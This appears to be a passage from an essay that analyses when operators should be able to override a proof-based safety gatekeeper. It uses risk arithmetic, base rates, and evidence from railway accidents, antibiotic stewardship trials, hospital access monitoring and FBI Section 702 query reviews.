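Let *e* be one in a million, *r* one in 1,000 and *h* 5%. The overrides contribute 0.001 × 0.05, or 50 in a million, so the total is 51 in a million. That is 51 times the certified figure, although 99.9% of the actions have a valid certificate.

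Better proofs that made the guarantee ten times as strong would reduce the total risk only from 51 to 50.1 in a million, whereas halving the number of overrides would reduce it to 26. To keep the risk from overrides as low as the risk from certified actions, operators could override at most one action in 50,000.

So the best way to make overrides safer may be to reduce how often they are needed. Pachl makes a similar argument about railways. Critics complain that cautious fallback procedures delay trains, and he replies that if procedures meant for rare exceptions noticeably affect service, the problem is that faults happen far too often.

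Suspending the gate can use up this allowance quickly, because every action during the suspension counts as an override. If a controller acts once a second and operators suspend the gate for one hour a month, about one action in 730 is an override.

The bound also assumes that *e* is correct, although the world model may be wrong or an override may have left the system in a state that no proof covers.

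More importantly, the bound counts only the harm done by actions, not by refusing them. A dam with no override would score perfectly on the second term even if a refusal flooded the town. Deciding whether to have an override requires comparing the two kinds of mistake.

### Why a better gatekeeper makes overrides less trustworthy

Let *w* be the share of blocks that are wrong. Suppose operators override 90% of the wrong blocks and 5% of the right ones, which would be impressive under pressure. Here is what happens to 1,000 blocks from a mediocre gatekeeper and 1,000 from a very good one:

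| | *w* = 20% | *w* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 200 | 10 |
| Right blocks | 800 | 990 |
| Correct overrides | 180 | 9 |
| Mistaken overrides | 40 | 49.5 |
| Share of overrides that are mistaken | 18% | 85% |

The operators are equally skilled in both columns, but the better gatekeeper makes few wrong blocks, so a larger share of overrides are mistaken. To bring that share back down to 18%, operators would have to override only about one in 500 correct blocks, instead of one in 20.

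An override can still be worth having when most of its uses are mistakes. Let *B* be the loss that a correct override prevents and *M* the loss that a mistaken one causes. Overriding pays on average if:

0.9 × *w* × *B* > 0.05 × (1 − *w*) × *M*

Dividing both sides by *M* and by 0.9 × *w* gives:

*B* / *M* > (1 − *w*) / (18 × *w*)

When 20% of blocks are wrong, the right-hand side is about 0.22, so the override is worthwhile even if a wrong block does only a quarter as much damage as a mistaken override. When 1% are wrong, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the override is worthwhile only if a wrong block does at least 5.5 times as much damage as a mistaken override.

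At the dam, a wrong block could flood a town of 2,000, while a mistaken opening of the spillway would needlessly flood a house of four. The ratio of these harms is 500, so allowing overrides would reduce expected harm unless fewer than about one block in 9,000 were wrong. If a mistaken override could flood the town and a wrong block only the house, the ratio would be 0.002, and the same operators should have no override even with the mediocre gatekeeper. There is a good case for setting the rules separately for each type of action, because a single policy would be too strict for some actions and too lax for others.

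A bad gatekeeper is still worth improving. Suppose engineers change the prover so that it finds proofs for nearly all of the safe actions it used to block. Of the original 1,000 blocks, the 800 correct ones remain, along with about eight wrong ones. Operators still make 40 mistaken overrides, but the gatekeeper now admits about 192 safe actions without an override. Mistakes make up a larger share of overrides only because nearly all of the correct overrides are no longer needed.

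That also affects the risk bound. If only mistaken overrides cause harm, the better prover lowers *r* and raises *h*, and their product hardly changes. Improving the prover means fewer wrong blocks, but reducing the harm from overrides requires better judgement by operators or limits on what an override can do.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Operators learn from the blocks they see, so their override rates won't stay fixed at 90% for wrong blocks and 5% for right ones. With a very good gatekeeper, they may learn that it is usually right and become more deferential. Suppose they then override 60% of wrong blocks and 0.5% of right ones. At *w* = 1%, the share of overrides that are mistaken falls from 85% to about 45%, but operators let 40% of wrong blocks stand instead of 10%.

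Operators can also learn to ignore warnings. At Dieburg, the equipment showed the signaller a timeout message connected with a monitored level crossing three minutes before he reset the axle counter. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* describes this as a clear sign that a real train was in the section. He did not follow the rules for handling the message, possibly out of habit. The planners hadn't considered that trains stopping there would often trigger these messages, and signallers at Dieburg generally didn't understand why the messages mattered.

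The share of wrong blocks can also change suddenly. If a flood or a grid failure breaks an assumption in the world model, *w* might go from 1% to 50% in an afternoon. Operators with the original skills would then make 450 correct overrides and 25 mistaken ones per 1,000 blocks, so only about 5% of overrides would be mistaken. But a manager who had seen reports of 85% mistaken overrides during a quiet year might have abolished the override before the emergency.

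One answer is to make overriding easier when the runtime monitor reports that the sensor data no longer fit the model. This would work for many failures, but not for one like Pamplona, where the frozen sensors gave matching readings. Operators may also make worse judgments in a crisis. If they overrode 60% of the wrong blocks and 40% of the right ones, 40% of their overrides would be mistakes even if *w* were 50%.

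If staff can catch a mistaken override quickly enough to avoid nine tenths of the harm, *M* falls by nine tenths and the required ratio at *w* = 1% drops from 5.5 to 0.55. Quick review is therefore a good reason to permit overrides more freely, but only if the harm can be undone.

### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

Prior approval can prevent a mistake, but someone has to be available to give it. A later reviewer has more time and information, but the harm may already be done. Hospitals face this trade-off with antibiotics, whose use they want to limit without delaying treatment for seriously ill patients. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* lists a possible delay in starting the drug as a disadvantage of prior approval.

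Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, compared pharmacist approval of antibiotics with later review at four hospitals in North Carolina. They had planned for a pharmacist to approve certain antibiotics before the first dose, but the hospitals judged this infeasible, mainly because their leaders believed doctors did not want restrictions. In the version they tested, the patient could have the first dose without approval, but a pharmacist had to approve the rest. Each hospital used this system for six months and a review after about three days for another six.

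Pharmacists judged 20.4% of the prescriptions inappropriate at the early check and 41.0% at the later one. More laboratory cultures had come back by the third day, so a drug that was a sensible precaution at first could by then be clearly unnecessary. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that doctors prescribed twice as badly during the second system. Doctors rejected the pharmacist's advice 21% of the time after the early review and 31% after the later one.

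The early check also covered only weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., so it missed prescriptions written on a Saturday night, whereas the later reviewers could pick up weekend cases on Monday. An approval rule for overrides would need staff at all hours, since a flood can happen at any time.

The best parts of both systems seem compatible for overrides. The operator acts, someone else checks before the action continues or is repeated, and a fuller review follows once the facts are in. Recording what the operator knew at the time, as Jarmak recommends, would help reviewers avoid judging the decision by its outcome.

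The FBI's searches of intelligence data provide evidence about the effects of stricter approval. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and FBI staff may search the collection for an American's name or telephone number only if they meet certain conditions. These searches resemble emergency overrides in that staff are asking for an exception to a protection. The government has changed the controls on them several times.

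The biggest problem was batch jobs, in which one decision launches many searches. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) examined them. Government lawyers had found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After September 2023, when every batch job needed an FBI lawyer's approval, they found two.

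Approval probably helped a lot, but staff also ran far fewer batch jobs. The FBI approved 51 in the spring of 2022, but only 29 in the 21 months from September 2023. Other reforms took effect around the same time, and the inspector general did not try to separate their effects.

Staff could skip approval when a search might help avert a threat to life. They did so for only three batch jobs in over three years, so an emergency exception doesn't have to become routine the way the general exception did in Norway's hospitals. It's unclear from this count whether staff should have used the exception more often.

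A second person can still miss an obvious problem. In one case, an FBI employee correctly wrote on the form that seven searches needed the Deputy Director's approval. The reviewing lawyer approved them without pointing out that this approval was missing, and the employee ran the searches.

### Does review deter misuse?

The clearest evidence that it does comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which followed 444 employees of a large American medical centre after the centre's software detected them opening patient records without permission. The centre chose 219 of them at random and emailed them that night to say it had identified the access, which was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

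Over the seven-month study, four of the people who got the email (2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of those who didn't. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so learning that someone had noticed was enough to stop nearly everyone. This is a large effect for one email, but it comes from a single hospital. One author worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. The paper also calls the trial non-randomised, although it describes a random choice.

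The trial studied employees who had no good reason to look. Almost all of the repeat violations in the group without emails involved the same patient as before, so many of these employees were probably checking on someone they knew. The operator at Illiopolis and the signallers in Germany believed their equipment was faulty, and knowing that someone would review the decision might not have changed that belief.

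Review has worked less well where people are exercising judgement. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* reports a trial of 21,842 admissions at ten hospitals, in which specialists reviewed the antibiotics that patients were due to take home. Doctors prescribed these antibiotics as often and for as long as before, although their choices improved for some patients with uncomplicated infections.

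Any benefit may also depend on continuing the reviews. In *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention*, specialists at a university hospital visited doctors on the wards to discuss their use of carbapenems, a powerful class of antibiotics. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month, then apparently jumped by 14.9% when the visits ended after six months.

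Sending a message promptly after every override should be an easy and effective way to discourage people from abusing the power. Preventing honest mistakes will take more than that.

### Does fear of blame deter justified overrides?

Fear of review led some Norwegian hospital staff to avoid records they needed. The FBI's experience suggests that this fear could have a much larger effect, although the evidence is less direct.

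FBI searches involving Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. By 2025, at least three people checked each search that the FBI had identified as involving an American, one beforehand and two afterwards. Justice Department officials suggested that the decline was due to the paperwork, "audit fatigue" from constant questions, and fear of discipline for simple mistakes. Nobody has studied the causes systematically, but part of the decline must be an improvement, since many of the earlier searches were improper or unnecessary.

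The fear is understandable, because the Department of Justice describes the FBI's accountability measures as covering improper searches "whether intentional or not". In the year from April 2024, government lawyers found that 68 of about 9,089 searches failed the legal standard. Of those, 37 failed only because of a mistyped search term, and just 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The NRC, by contrast, tells nuclear operators that it will punish only unreasonable departures, which seems much better for an override that people have to use in a hurry.

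Some people find ways around review. In Anderson and colleagues' survey, 31% of the doctors who answered said they had at least once chosen a different antibiotic to avoid the pharmacist. PCLOB reports anecdotal evidence that FBI staff were reading data by hand instead of searching it. At a dam, an engineer who wanted to avoid an override report might declare a gauge faulty or get someone to loosen the specification.

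Practice may reduce staff's fear of searching. FBI searches in specially sensitive categories rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to staff becoming familiar with the rules. Almost every witness who spoke to DOJ OIG wanted a training system in which staff could try out searches without risking a reportable violation. Several worried that a planned tool, which would score each proposed search as low, medium or high risk, might lead staff to abandon a proper search after a high score instead of fixing its wording or asking a lawyer.

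Reviewers could make blame more even-handed by also examining blocks that nobody overrode. A random sample of all blocks would reveal cases where people should have overridden a block but didn't, and would let the organisation estimate *w*. The sample has to be large, because if 1% of blocks are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no wrong blocks more than a third of the time.
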